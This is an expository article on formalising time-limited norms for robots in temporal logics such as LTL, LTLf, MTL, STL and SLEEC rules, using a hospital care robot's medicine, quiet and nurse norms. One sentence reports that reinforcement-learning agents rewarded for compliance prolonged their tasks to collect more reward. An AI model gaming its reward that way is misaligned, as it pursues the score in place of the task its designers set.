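# Temporal-logic encodings of norms with deadlines and durations for robots

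## Norms with time limits and the logics that express them

Temporal logics are formal languages for describing how things unfold over time. Computer scientists began using them in the 1970s to check that programs behave correctly, and roboticists now use them to state what a robot should do, in what order and by when. Some of these requirements are norms, which are rules about what an agent ought to do or avoid, and everyday norms very often have a time limit.

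A care robot on a hospital ward might work under three norms. It must deliver medicine within 30 minutes of a patient's request (the medicine norm). It must make no noise for 60 minutes after the patient falls asleep (the quiet norm). If the medicine is late, the robot must tell a nurse within 5 minutes (the nurse norm).

Suppose a visitor photographs the ward at 14:20, when the robot is in the corridor with the medicine in its tray. The photograph doesn't show whether the robot has broken the medicine norm, because that depends on whether the request came at 14:00 or at 13:40. A photograph of the robot beeping beside a sleeping patient is also not enough to tell whether it has broken a norm, because the patient may have fallen asleep ten minutes ago or three hours ago. Checking the nurse norm requires knowing when the request came, whether the medicine arrived, and what the robot has told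 the nurse since.

Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on what comes later. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, consider a robot that is looking for a TV remote and must also reach a charger within 60 time steps. A step away from the charger does no harm early on, but late in the window it may leave too little time to get there. They point out that a one-step prediction is enough to enforce a rule such as "never enter this region", but not a rule with a time window. A designer could add a timer to the description of the present situation, but somebody would still have to decide what starts the timer, what stops it and what should happen in between, and those decisions are the content of the norm.

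A norm still holds after a robot breaks it. If a robot delivers medicine after 40 minutes, it remains true that the medicine ought to have arrived within 30, which is why the delivery counts as late and the robot is obliged to message the nurse. Norms differ in this way from goals and physical constraints. When a robot fails to reach a goal, its planner may drop the goal and pick another. A robot cannot break a physical constraint at all, so no plan will take it through a closed door.

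Real rules can conflict, so that a robot has to break one of them to proceed. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a gap of one metre when they pass a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. A self-driving car that meets a badly parked vehicle on a narrow road with such a line may have to break one of these rules to get past. Both rules remain in force whichever one it breaks.

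Temporal logic does not by itself distinguish norms from goals or laws of physics. A formula is true or false of a course of events, and the same formula could express any of the three. It expresses a norm when people accept that a course of events can make it false and count that as a violation. The logic specifies exactly which courses of events comply with the norm and which violate it.

### Traces and operators

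Temporal-logic formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment and cannot be broken down into simpler statements. The examples here use five: *request* (the patient asks for medicine), *deliver* (the robot hands it over), *asleep* (the patient is asleep), *wake* (the patient wakes up) and *noise* (the robot is making noise). A trace is a sequence of sets, each containing the propositions that are true at one moment. In the trace {request}, { }, {deliver}, the patient asks for medicine, none of the five propositions is true at the next moment, and then the robot hands over the medicine.

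In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) build a robot's trace by adding an entry whenever a proposition changes its truth value, and mention sampling at fixed intervals as an alternative. The choice matters for norms about duration. If entries mark changes, a minute of unbroken silence and an hour of it each produce a single entry, so the trace does not record how long the silence lasted. With one reading per minute, the hour produces sixty entries.

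Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the standard logic of traces. It goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), in which Pnueli adapted a tense logic from philosophy to reason about programs that run without end, such as operating systems. Pnueli noted that the framework also covers programs that drive robots. The 1977 system had only "eventually" and "always" as temporal operators. Today's version adds "next" and "until", and authors define a few more from these.

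The table gives each operator with a trace on which the formula holds and one on which it fails, both evaluated from the first moment. The sign ¬ means "not". The results are the same whether a trace ends where the table ends it or repeats its last entry forever.

| Formula | True when | Holds on | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X *deliver* (next) | *deliver* is true one step later | {request}, {deliver} | {request}, { }, {deliver} |
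| F *deliver* (eventually) | *deliver* is true now or at some later moment | {request}, { }, {deliver} | {request}, { }, { } |
| G ¬*noise* (always) | *noise* is false now and at every later moment | {asleep}, {asleep}, {asleep} | {asleep}, {asleep, noise}, {asleep} |
| ¬*noise* U *wake* (until) | the patient wakes at some point, with no noise before then | {asleep}, {asleep}, {wake} | {asleep}, {asleep}, {asleep} |
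| ¬*noise* W *wake* (weak until) | as for until, except that the patient may never wake if there is never any noise | {asleep}, {asleep}, {asleep} | {asleep}, {asleep, noise}, {wake} |
| *wake* R ¬*noise* (release) | there is no noise up to and including the moment of waking, or none ever | {asleep}, {asleep}, {wake}, {noise} | {asleep}, {asleep}, {wake, noise} |

The operators F, G and weak until can all be defined from until (U). The formula p U q is true at moment i when q is true at some moment j, at i or later, and p is true at every moment from i up to but not including j. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F¬p, since p always holds exactly when ¬p never does. Weak until does not require q ever to become true. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) defines it as p holding until either q holds or time ends. This is usually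 the better choice for a rule about sleeping patients, since a robot that keeps silent all night should not violate the rule because the patient stayed asleep.

The two arguments of release are easy to reverse by mistake. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) defines p R q as ¬(¬p U ¬q), so q is the condition that must hold and p is the event that lifts it. *LeanLTL* (2025), which presents a framework for these logics in the proof assistant Lean, swaps the two roles in its verbal explanation of release. The table uses the 2014 definition. Its last row also shows how release differs from weak until, because a robot that first beeps at the moment of waking satisfies ¬*noise* W *wake* but not *wake* R ¬*noise*.

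The place of a negation matters just as much. Tumova and colleagues give an example specification for a robot that should, among other things, avoid an epoxy floor, but their printed formula contains ¬G *epoxy*, which is true of any trace on which the robot is off the epoxy at least once. Keeping the robot off the epoxy altogether requires G ¬*epoxy*. Similarly, ¬G *noise* would permit a robot to beep through most of the night.

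Operators can also appear together in one formula. With → for "if … then", the formula G (*request* → F *deliver*) is true when a delivery follows every request. Pnueli used this pattern for an operating system that grants every request it receives. Another common pattern is G F p, which is true when p keeps recurring forever. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues list an "obligation formula" among the standard patterns, but the term covers any formula of the form G p ∨ F q (∨ means "or") and does not refer to what anyone ought to do.

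The request pattern resembles the medicine norm but has no time limit, so it is true of a trace on which the medicine arrives three weeks later. On an infinite trace, no finite wait can make it false, because the delivery may still come. Pnueli left clocks out on purpose. Earlier work had used an explicit clock, which Pnueli thought too powerful for the properties at issue, and the paper sets aside whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds.

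### Traces that end

LTL assumes infinite traces, which suit an operating system better than a robot whose shift ends at 22:00 or one that learns from fixed-length training episodes. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied LTL on finite traces under the name LTLf. LTLf keeps the syntax of LTL, but "eventually" now means by the last moment of the trace, and "always" means at every moment through the last.

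Some familiar formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F *charger* is true when the robot returns to its charger infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it is true exactly when the robot is at the charger at the last moment. A robot that charges every hour but ends its shift in the corridor therefore fails the formula, while one that first visits the charger at the last moment satisfies it. The pattern G (*request* → F *deliver*) keeps more of its meaning because the implication separates the two operators, but the end of the trace acts as a deadline. If a request comes one minute before the end of the shift and the robot doesn't deliver in that minute, the formula is false, even though the robot would still have had 29 minutes under the medicine norm.

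"Next" needs care for the same reason, because the last moment has no successor. At that moment, strong next is false and weak next is true, whatever formula follows the operator. Suppose the robot must acknowledge each request at the following step, and a request arrives at the last step. The robot has then violated the norm if it is written with strong next but not if it is written with weak next, so whoever writes the formula is deciding whether the end of a shift excuses the robot.

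Another problem is deciding whether any trace can satisfy a given set of norms. For LTLf this problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) reports that the problem becomes NP-complete, which researchers believe is easier, when the trace length is bounded.

### Clock time and measured quantities

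Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals to the operators of LTL, so a formula can express "eventually, within 30 minutes". Its basic statements are still atomic propositions, and each entry in a trace has a timestamp.

Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. STL replaces some or all of the propositions with statements about measured quantities. At each time t, a signal x gives the values of one or more quantities, such as the sound level at the bedside or the robot's distance from the bed. The basic predicates have the form μ(x(t)) ≥ 0, where the function μ turns the measurements into a single number. For example, "The sound level is at most 40 decibels" becomes 40 − sound ≥ 0.

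From predicates one builds formulas with ¬, ∧ ("and") and an until that carries an interval. Their truth at time t works as follows:

- A predicate is true at t when μ(x(t)) ≥ 0.
- ¬φ is true at t when φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at t when both parts are.
- φ U[a,b] ψ is true at t when ψ is true at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ is true from t until t′.
- F[a,b] φ is true at t when φ is true at some time between t + a and t + b.
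- G[a,b] φ is true at t when φ is true at every time between t + a and t + b.

The last two are again abbreviations, with F[a,b] φ short for "true U[a,b] φ" and G[a,b] φ for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ. Authors differ on whether φ must still hold at the instant t′ when ψ holds, but the choice does not affect F and G.

The interval counts from the moment of evaluation, so F[0,30] covers 14:00 to 14:30 when evaluated at 14:00, and 15:10 to 15:40 when evaluated at 15:10. A time limit can therefore run from the event that starts it. Intervals can also be nested. Maler and Ničković (2013), in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describe a circuit in which, after a trigger, a signal must fall below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The part after the trigger is F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1). Their version of STL accepts both true-or-false and numerical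 signals, so a formula can combine a proposition like *deliver* with a sound level.

Tumova and colleagues note that checking a system against a formula and constructing a system that satisfies it are generally decidable problems for LTL, but generally undecidable for the more expressive STL.

### How far a signal is from the limit

A robot that hums at 41 decibels and one that plays a siren both break a 40-decibel limit, and a verdict of true or false treats them alike. Spatial robustness replaces the verdict with a number. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, define it by rules that mirror the truth conditions, writing ρ for the number:

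- For a predicate, ρ is the value μ(x(t)) itself.
- For ¬φ, it is the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of the two values, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- For G[a,b] φ, it is the minimum of φ's robustness over the interval.
- For F[a,b] φ, it is the maximum of φ's robustness over the interval.

Until combines the two. For each candidate time t′, it takes the smaller of ψ's robustness at t′ and φ's lowest robustness before t′, and its overall robustness is the largest of these values.

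Here is a small signal, with one reading per minute as the robot approaches a bed. The limits are 40 decibels of sound and a distance of 1 metre.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (dB) | 34 | 38 | 39 | 36 | 33 |
| 40 − sound | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Distance (m) | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 − distance | −5 | −3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The formula G[0,4] (sound ≤ 40) has robustness min(6, 2, 1, 4, 7) = 1. The formula F[0,4] (distance ≤ 1) has robustness max(−5, −3, −0.5, 0.5, 0.2) = 0.5. Their conjunction gets the smaller value, 0.5.

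The signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the signal may or may not satisfy the formula, because the formula and its negation both score zero. Donzé and Maler restate a result by Fainekos and Pappas that if the robustness is r, the verdict stays the same under any disturbance that shifts every predicate's value by less than |r|. In the example, errors of less than half a decibel and half a metre cannot change the verdict on the conjunction.

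Taking the minimum in that sentence also has a weakness, because it compares decibels with metres. If the distance were measured in centimetres, it would be 50, and the sound would determine the conjunction's robustness, which would be 1. Designers who combine quantities therefore have to choose a scale for each. Another weakness matters more for norms about duration. The robustness of an "always" formula depends only on the worst moment, so a single beep at 45 decibels and a full hour at 45 decibels both score −5.

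Robustness handles deadlines no better. If the window is shortened to two minutes, F[0,2] (distance ≤ 1) has robustness max(−5, −3, −0.5) = −0.5. The robot reaches the bed at minute 3, one minute late, but a second robot that followed the same path and then stopped permanently at 1.5 metres would get the same score. Because the measure misses shifts along the time axis, Donzé and Maler also introduced time robustness, which measures how far events could move in time before the formula's truth value changes.

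## Obligations to achieve, to maintain and to act at once

A robot keeps the medicine norm by acting once at any moment in the half hour, but it keeps the quiet norm only if it is silent throughout the hour. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, call these achievement obligations and maintenance obligations respectively. A customer who has 30 days to pay an invoice has an achievement obligation, because one payment before the deadline is enough. A customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account has a maintenance obligation. Most prohibitions with a time limit are maintenance obligations.

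An agent must meet a punctual obligation at the moment it comes into force. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) defines punctual obligations alongside the other two kinds. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, get the same effect by setting the time allowed to zero. Their example is a hotel employee who should have the entrance unlocked whenever a client is standing at it. The nurse norm is an achievement obligation because the robot has five minutes, but a ward could make it punctual by requiring the message at the moment the medicine becomes late.

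The kinds of obligation also differ in when a robot can break them. It can break a punctual obligation only at the moment of the trigger, and an achievement obligation only when the deadline arrives. It can break a maintenance obligation at any moment up to the deadline, and more than once. In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) insist that a maintenance obligation continues after a violation, so if a robot required to stay quiet beeps at 14:10, it must still be quiet at 14:11.

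Some deadlines involve no obligation. In an example that Governatori and colleagues discuss, the last train to Rome leaves at 22:05, and a traveller who misses it fails to get there but breaks no rule.

### Formulas for compliance and violation

β stands for the trigger, α for what the norm requires and δ for the deadline. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) give each kind of obligation a compliance formula, true of exactly the traces that keep the norm, and a violation formula, true of exactly the traces that break it. They hold that no LTLf formula expresses the obligation itself and cite *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) in support, but this claim is disputed.

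| Kind | Compliance formula | Violation formula |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G (β → α) | F (β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | G (β → (δ R α)) | F (β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | G (β → (α R ¬δ)) | F (β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

The formula p R q is true when q holds up to and including the moment p becomes true, or forever if p never does. The maintenance formula therefore requires α to hold until the deadline, when the obligation ends. The achievement formula is written as a constraint on the deadline, which must not arrive before the robot has acted. Since the robot can't delay the deadline, it can make the formula true only by acting first.

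The violation formulas are the negations of the compliance formulas. An "always" formula is false when its inner part is false at some moment, so ¬G (β → φ) is equivalent to F (β ∧ ¬φ). Since p R q abbreviates ¬(¬p U ¬q), negating a release formula gives an until formula. For maintenance this is ¬δ U ¬α, which is true when α fails and the deadline has not come earlier. For achievement it is ¬α U δ, which is true when the deadline comes and the agent has not acted before it.

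We need more propositions to apply these formulas on the ward. LTL has no clock, so we assume for now that a timer outside the formula supplies the deadlines (clock intervals can later do this inside the formula). Let *due* be true when the 30 minutes for the medicine run out, *doze* at the moment the patient falls asleep, and *hour* when 60 minutes have passed since then. Let *late* be true at the moment the medicine becomes late, and *tell* when the robot messages the nurse.

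| Norm | Compliance formula | Kept on | Broken on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse norm, punctual version | G (*late* → *tell*) | {late, tell}, { } | {late}, {tell} |
| Quiet norm | G (*doze* → (*hour* R ¬*noise*)) | {doze}, { }, {hour}, {noise} | {doze}, {noise}, {hour} |
| Medicine norm | G (*request* → (*deliver* R ¬*due*)) | {request}, {deliver}, {due} | {request}, { }, {due}, {deliver} |

The violation formula for the medicine norm is F (*request* ∧ (¬*deliver* U *due*)). In the broken trace, a request occurs at the first moment and *due* is true at the third, with no delivery at the first or second, so the formula is true. The delivery at the fourth moment makes no difference. In the trace that keeps the norm, the robot delivers at the second moment, before *due*, so ¬*deliver* U *due* is false at the request. Noise after *hour* does not break the quiet norm, but noise one step after *doze*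 does, because it satisfies ¬*hour* U *noise*. The punctual version of the nurse norm is the strictest, since even a message one step after *late* breaks it.

It matters that *doze* describes an event. If the trigger were *asleep*, it would be true at every moment of sleep, so if the patient slept past *hour*, the norm would come into force again at the next moment. Since the timer would already have gone off, the robot would have to keep silent until some later *hour*, even after the patient woke up.

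A trace with no requests also satisfies the medicine formula, because the trigger never occurs. This is logically harmless, but Neufeld and colleagues found that it caused problems in training. Agents rewarded for compliance at every step prolonged their tasks to collect more reward, so the researchers penalise violations instead. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) and *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) use the same three violation formulas.

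Broersen, in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (2006), remarks that one can rewrite maintenance obligations as achievement obligations, and the table shows one way to do it. Replacing α with δ and δ with ¬α in the achievement formula gives δ R α, the maintenance formula. So "be quiet until the patient wakes" has the same formula as "the patient must wake before you make a noise". The formula does not specify who is responsible for the waking, so a robot could gently shake the patient awake to start vacuuming sooner and still comply. The 60-minute version of the norm has no such loophole, because the robot cannot make an hour pass faster.

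### Why an achievement obligation needs a deadline

Without a deadline, the medicine norm becomes G (*request* → F *deliver*), which no finite wait can make false. Broersen gives the example of an obligation to stop smoking, where the smoker can always reply that he will stop later. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk make the same point about a seller who must hand out a receipt but has no deadline for doing so.

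The general distinction in computer science between safety and liveness properties covers this case. A property of infinite traces is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. Informally, safety means nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means something good eventually does.

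The undated medicine norm is a liveness property. Any finite record of the ward, however many requests the robot has ignored, can be extended to satisfy G (*request* → F *deliver*) by adding one delivery and no further requests. The dated norm is a safety property. Any trace that breaks G (*request* → (*deliver* R ¬*due*)) contains a request and then a *due* with no delivery before it, and nothing after that *due* can make the formula true. The punctual and maintenance formulas are safety properties for the same reason. A program watching the robot can therefore report a breach of the dated norm at the moment of *due*, but it can never establish a breach of the undated norm, however long it watches.

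Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, formalise a promise with no fixed date as a claim that at some future moment the agent ought to perform the act. This does not rule out indefinite delay, because that moment may still lie ahead however long the agent waits.

Broersen considers the objection that a borrower can seemingly violate an undated obligation to return a library book by burning the book. Broersen accepts that the example has force and suggests that one could add a duty to keep compliance possible. But this would not help with an obligation to stop smoking, since it is hard to see how anyone could destroy their own ability to stop. It would also be contrived to read the library rule as requiring only that borrowers not destroy books.

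I think the definition of liveness explains what is going on here.

The test allows any continuation, even one in which a burnt book reappears on the shelf. If we allow only physically possible continuations, some finite records can no longer be extended to fulfil an obligation, even one without a deadline. For example, a robot that pours the only dose down the drain has violated an obligation to deliver it, even if no deadline was set. Delay alone does not violate such an obligation, although it is the more likely failure.

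### An operator for deadlines

A compliance formula is true or false of a single trace. Another approach treats the obligation itself as true or false at a moment with many possible futures. By the mid-1990s, logics of obligation could express obligations to act immediately, as soon as possible, before a deadline or periodically. Broersen's 2006 operator developed from a version in computation tree logic (CTL), where time branches and a formula can begin with E, meaning "there is a future on which".

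The CTL version, O(ρ ≤ δ), means that ρ ought to happen no later than δ. It uses a proposition V, which is true when there is a violation. O(ρ ≤ δ) holds at a moment if, on every future from that moment, V is true whenever δ arrives and ρ has not yet happened. In symbols, this is ¬E (¬ρ U (¬ρ ∧ δ ∧ ¬V)).

Several sensible properties follow from the definition:

- If the robot ought to bring medicine and water together before *due*, it ought to bring medicine before *due*. In general, one may replace ρ by anything that ρ implies.
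- If the robot ought to deliver before a doctor arrives, it ought to deliver before a surgeon arrives, since a surgeon is a doctor. One may replace δ by anything that implies δ.
- If the robot ought to bring medicine before *due* and ought to bring water before *due*, it does not follow that it ought to bring both at the same moment. It may make two trips.

The first of these has a counterintuitive consequence. Delivering the medicine implies delivering it or throwing it away, so the robot also ought to deliver it or throw it away before *due*. Philosophers call this Ross's paradox, after a similar case about posting or burning a letter. Soldà and colleagues also object, on practical grounds, to obligations that follow logically from others. If a single payment fulfils many obligations that nobody stated, nobody can count how many an agent has fulfilled or violated.

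A more serious flaw is that the definition makes anything the agent achieves before the deadline obligatory. Suppose the robot is handing over a glass of water right now, though nobody asked for one. Then no future from this moment reaches noon without a delivery of water, so the condition in the definition holds trivially, and the robot counts as obliged to deliver water before noon. This happens because the definition describes an obligation only by what would violate it. A possible remedy is to add conditions for success.

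The 2006 version adds agents. Broersen writes O_A(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) for an obligation on a group A, where ξ, something bad for the group, replaces the general V. For instance, Dutch drivers must signal before they turn off or risk a fine. The obligation holds when A has no strategy that leads to δ while avoiding both ρ up to that point and ξ when δ arrives. If ξ can never be true, A cannot reach δ without ρ, so the norm is a hard constraint. If ξ is always true, every such obligation holds trivially, and the operator does not distinguish good conduct from bad. The definition still makes ρ obligatory whenever ρ is already true, which was also a flaw of the CTL version.

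The driving example also shows that δ need not be a real deadline, since a driver who never turns off never has to signal. Broersen therefore calls δ a deadline only when the agents cannot prevent it. The end of a half hour qualifies, but the return in "Deliver the medicine before you return to the charger" does not, because a robot could put off charging rather than deliver the medicine.

### Cases at the edge of a deadline

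If the robot hands over the medicine at the step when *due* becomes true, it is too late under *deliver* R ¬*due*, because release requires ¬*due* to hold at the moment of delivery as well. The act is also too late under Governatori and colleagues' templates, where an obligation ends only at the instant after the act. Their invoice rule allows for this by placing the violation on day 31 of a 30-day term. Broersen, by contrast, accepts an act at the same moment as δ, and Soldà and colleagues treat the deadline as the last chance to comply. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) also counts an act at the deadline as in time.

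A designer who wants this more lenient reading can write ¬*due* W *deliver*. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) defines an equivalent "non-strict release", which here gives *deliver* R (*deliver* ∨ ¬*due*). The designer could also keep the strict formula and set the timer to go off one step later. The choice between release and weak until also determines whether the robot may make noise at the step when the quiet hour ends.

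Deadlines that are events may never come. Say the robot must bring the medicine before the doctor's round, and the hospital cancels the round. If *due* now stands for the start of the round, the choice of operator decides whether a robot that never delivers has complied:

| Requirement after a request | Delivery at the step of *due* | No *due* and no delivery |
|---|---|---|
| *deliver* R ¬*due* | Broken | Kept |
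| ¬*due* W *deliver* | Kept | Kept |
| ¬*due* U *deliver* | Kept | Broken |
| ¬*due* U (*deliver* ∧ ¬*due*) | Broken | Broken |

The until versions require a delivery even if the deadline never arrives, so they reintroduce a liveness requirement. If the round never starts on an infinite trace, no finite record shows that the robot has failed to deliver. The definition in *Proving Regulatory Compliance* requires the act to occur somewhere in the trace, so it behaves like ¬*due* U *deliver* here.

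For maintenance obligations, *until* is usually the wrong operator, as in the example of the patient who never wakes. Soldà and colleagues give the example of a person who must stay in quarantine from a positive test until a negative one. With *until*, someone who never tests negative would violate the obligation. Rong and Ding use *until* for a borrower who owes interest every year until the principal is repaid, and their *until* requires the closing event to occur at some point. Soldà and colleagues reject both *until* and *release* for deadlines that may never arrive, but they are discussing formulas that apply these operators to obligations. In a compliance formula, *release* clearly determines whether a trace complies when the deadline never arrives.

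Suppose the robot brings the medicine at 13:55 and the patient, who hasn't noticed, asks for it at 14:00. The compliance formula covers only the time from the request onwards, so the earlier delivery does not count and the robot must deliver again. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* distinguishes preemptive obligations, which an agent can discharge before they come into force, from non-preemptive ones. To make the medicine norm preemptive, a designer can replace the act *deliver* with a lasting state, such as the medicine being at the bedside. If that state already holds when the request comes, and the deadline has not arrived, the robot complies at once.

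Counting early acts can also cause errors. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, criticise a representation that records only an action and its deadline. Unless the system deletes the record of an old action, that action can discharge a new obligation of the same type, so yesterday's delivery could satisfy today's request. Similarly, pills left at the bedside yesterday could satisfy today's obligation to have pills there.

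Some obligations continue after a missed deadline, while others end. A customer who misses the date for payment still has to pay, but a baker who fails to deliver a cake in time for the wedding has no reason to bring it afterwards. Governatori and colleagues express this difference through the interval over which an obligation holds. The duty to pay starts with the invoice, has no end date and stops when the customer pays, while the duty to deliver the cake runs from the order to the wedding. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk instead have the designer list the norms whose obligations end at the deadline.

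Persistence is one of four yes-or-no features in the classification by Governatori and colleagues. The others are whether the deadline concerns achievement or maintenance, whether it belongs to an obligation or a permission, and whether there is an explicit sanction. They find that nine of the sixteen combinations make sense. Maintenance obligations never persist, by definition. In *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, a companion study of a marina berth contract, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) found no achievement obligations that lapse at the deadline. This is evidence from only one contract, but it suggests that obligations that lapse, such as the one to deliver a wedding cake, may be the exception.

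The medicine norm presumably persists as well, since a patient in pain would rather have the medicine late than never. The formula G (*request* → (*deliver* R ¬*due*)) cannot express this, because it is false from the missed deadline onwards whatever the robot does. The designer needs a second, separate formula, G (*request* → F *deliver*). A robot that delivers ten minutes late then breaks only the first formula, while a robot that never delivers breaks both. Joining the formulas with "and" would remove this difference. Whenever a *due* follows every request, the joint formula is true on exactly the same traces as the first.

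A single deadline proposition also causes errors when requests come close together. Suppose the patient asks for medicine at 14:00, receives it at 14:05, and asks for another dose at 14:10. The timer for the first request makes *due* true at 14:30. If the robot brings the second dose at 14:35, it has taken only 25 minutes, but the formula is violated because *due* became true between the request and the delivery. The designer can cancel the timer at each delivery, give every request its own deadline proposition, or use a logic whose formulas can express a 30-minute limit from each request.

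## Deadlines and durations in clock time

Metric and signal temporal logic can express the medicine norm without an outside timer. With time in minutes, the norm is G (*request* → F[0,30] *deliver*), which is true when a delivery follows every request within 30 minutes. Each request has its own 30-minute window, so a dose requested at 14:10 and delivered at 14:35 is on time even if an earlier request's window ended at 14:30.

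The formula does not require a separate delivery for each request. If the patient asks for a painkiller at 14:00 and a sleeping pill at 14:10, one delivery at 14:20 falls inside both windows and satisfies both requests. A designer who wants two deliveries needs a separate proposition for each medicine.

The quiet norm becomes G (*doze* → G[0,60] ¬*noise*), and a designer with a sound meter can replace ¬*noise* with *sound* ≤ 40. The nurse norm is G ((*request* ∧ G[0,30] ¬*deliver*) → F[30,35] *tell*). Both intervals count from the request, so a robot that has not delivered by minute 30 must message the nurse between minutes 30 and 35.

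These intervals include their endpoints, so a delivery at exactly minute 30 is on time, and a beep at exactly minute 60 still breaks the quiet norm. Under *deliver* R ¬*due*, by contrast, a delivery at the step of *due* is late.

### Nesting one window inside another

The robot may be vacuuming when the patient falls asleep. A reasonable ward would give it two minutes to stop and then require an hour of silence, which is written G (*doze* → F[0,2] G[0,60] ¬*noise*). The part after the arrow is true if an unbroken hour of silence begins within the first two minutes. Any noise between minute 2 and minute 60 makes it false, because every hour that starts by minute 2 includes that whole period. After minute 60, whether noise is allowed depends on when the robot went quiet. For example, if it stopped vacuuming after 30 seconds, it may beep at minute 61.

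Swapping the two operators gives G[0,60] F[0,2] ¬*noise*, which is true when, at every moment of the hour, the next silent moment is at most two minutes away. A robot that repeatedly vacuums for 90 seconds and pauses for 30 satisfies this formula, although it makes noise for 45 minutes of the hour. The mistake is easy to miss in testing because every robot that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the swapped one. The swapped order is right for a different kind of norm, such as checking on a patient at least every two minutes for an hour.

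### Counting steps instead of reading a clock

Plain LTL has no intervals, but if a trace has one entry per minute, a formula can measure time by counting entries. F[0,30] *deliver* becomes *deliver* ∨ X (*deliver* ∨ X (*deliver* ∨ …)), with 30 uses of "next". The quiet norm needs 60, with "and" in place of "or". With one entry per second, these become 1,800 and 3,600. If the trace is finite, the designer must also choose between strong and weak "next" for each use.

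A counter is more compact. The designer adds a number to the description of the situation, sets it to zero when a request comes, and raises it by one at each step until the robot delivers. The norm is then that the counter never passes 30. If one delivery answers all outstanding requests, a single counter is enough, because the oldest request always has the earliest deadline. If each request needs its own delivery, the designer needs a counter for each outstanding request. For the quiet norm, the counter restarts whenever the patient falls asleep again, because the latest window ends last.

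A counter increases the number of situations a planner must keep track of. With one-minute steps, the counter has 31 values, plus one for "no request outstanding", so a planner that distinguishes 1,000 situations on the ward without the counter must distinguish up to 32,000 with it. With one-second steps, the maximum is about 1.8 million.

Longer steps reduce computation, but they can change the verdict. Suppose a norm requires delivery within 30 minutes of a request, and a log records each event by the minute shown on the clock. A request at 14:00:50 and a delivery at 14:30:55 are 30 minutes and 5 seconds apart, so the delivery is late, but their entries are only 30 steps apart, so the norm counts as kept. With ten-minute steps, a request at 14:00 and a delivery at 14:39 are three steps apart, so a 39-minute wait is counted as 30 minutes.

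An on-time delivery never counts as late under this rounding, though a late one may count as on time. With the quiet norm, the rounding can make a permitted beep count as a violation. If the patient falls asleep at 14:00:50 and the robot beeps at 15:00:55, the hour is over, but the entries are 60 steps apart, so the beep is treated as falling within the hour. A log that records only what is true at the instant of each reading would miss a ten-second beep between two readings.

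### A rule language for people who do not write formulas

The people who know what a ward's norms should be are mostly nurses, lawyers and ethicists, and few of them read temporal logic. Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, presented a tool for a language that stays close to English. Its rules are known as SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The ward's three norms fit into two of them:

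- **when** MedicineRequest **then** DeliverMedicine **within** 30 minutes **otherwise** TellNurse **within** 5 minutes
- **when** PatientAsleep **then not** MakeNoise **within** 60 minutes

In SLEEC rules, capitalized names denote events, which happen at an instant. A rule can also refer to measures, such as *patientStressed*, which the robot reads when it needs them. Every time limit must be a number, although fuzzy versions of SLEEC rules exist for words like "promptly".

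Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define what the rules mean on traces whose entries carry a set of events, a value for every measure and a whole-number time. Suppose the trigger occurs at time d:

- "e within t" is true when e occurs at some time from d to d + t. If it does not, the violation happens at d + t.
- "not e within t" is true when e occurs at no time from d to d + t. Otherwise the violation happens when e first occurs.
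- "A otherwise B" is true when A is true, or when A's violation happens at some entry and B is true counting from that entry.

The formula F[0,t] e requires event e to occur within time t, and G[0,t] ¬e forbids e throughout that time. If a rule has no time limit, t is zero, so "when A then B" requires B at the moment A occurs. The limit may also depend on a measured value, so a ward could allow more time when the pharmacy is busy.

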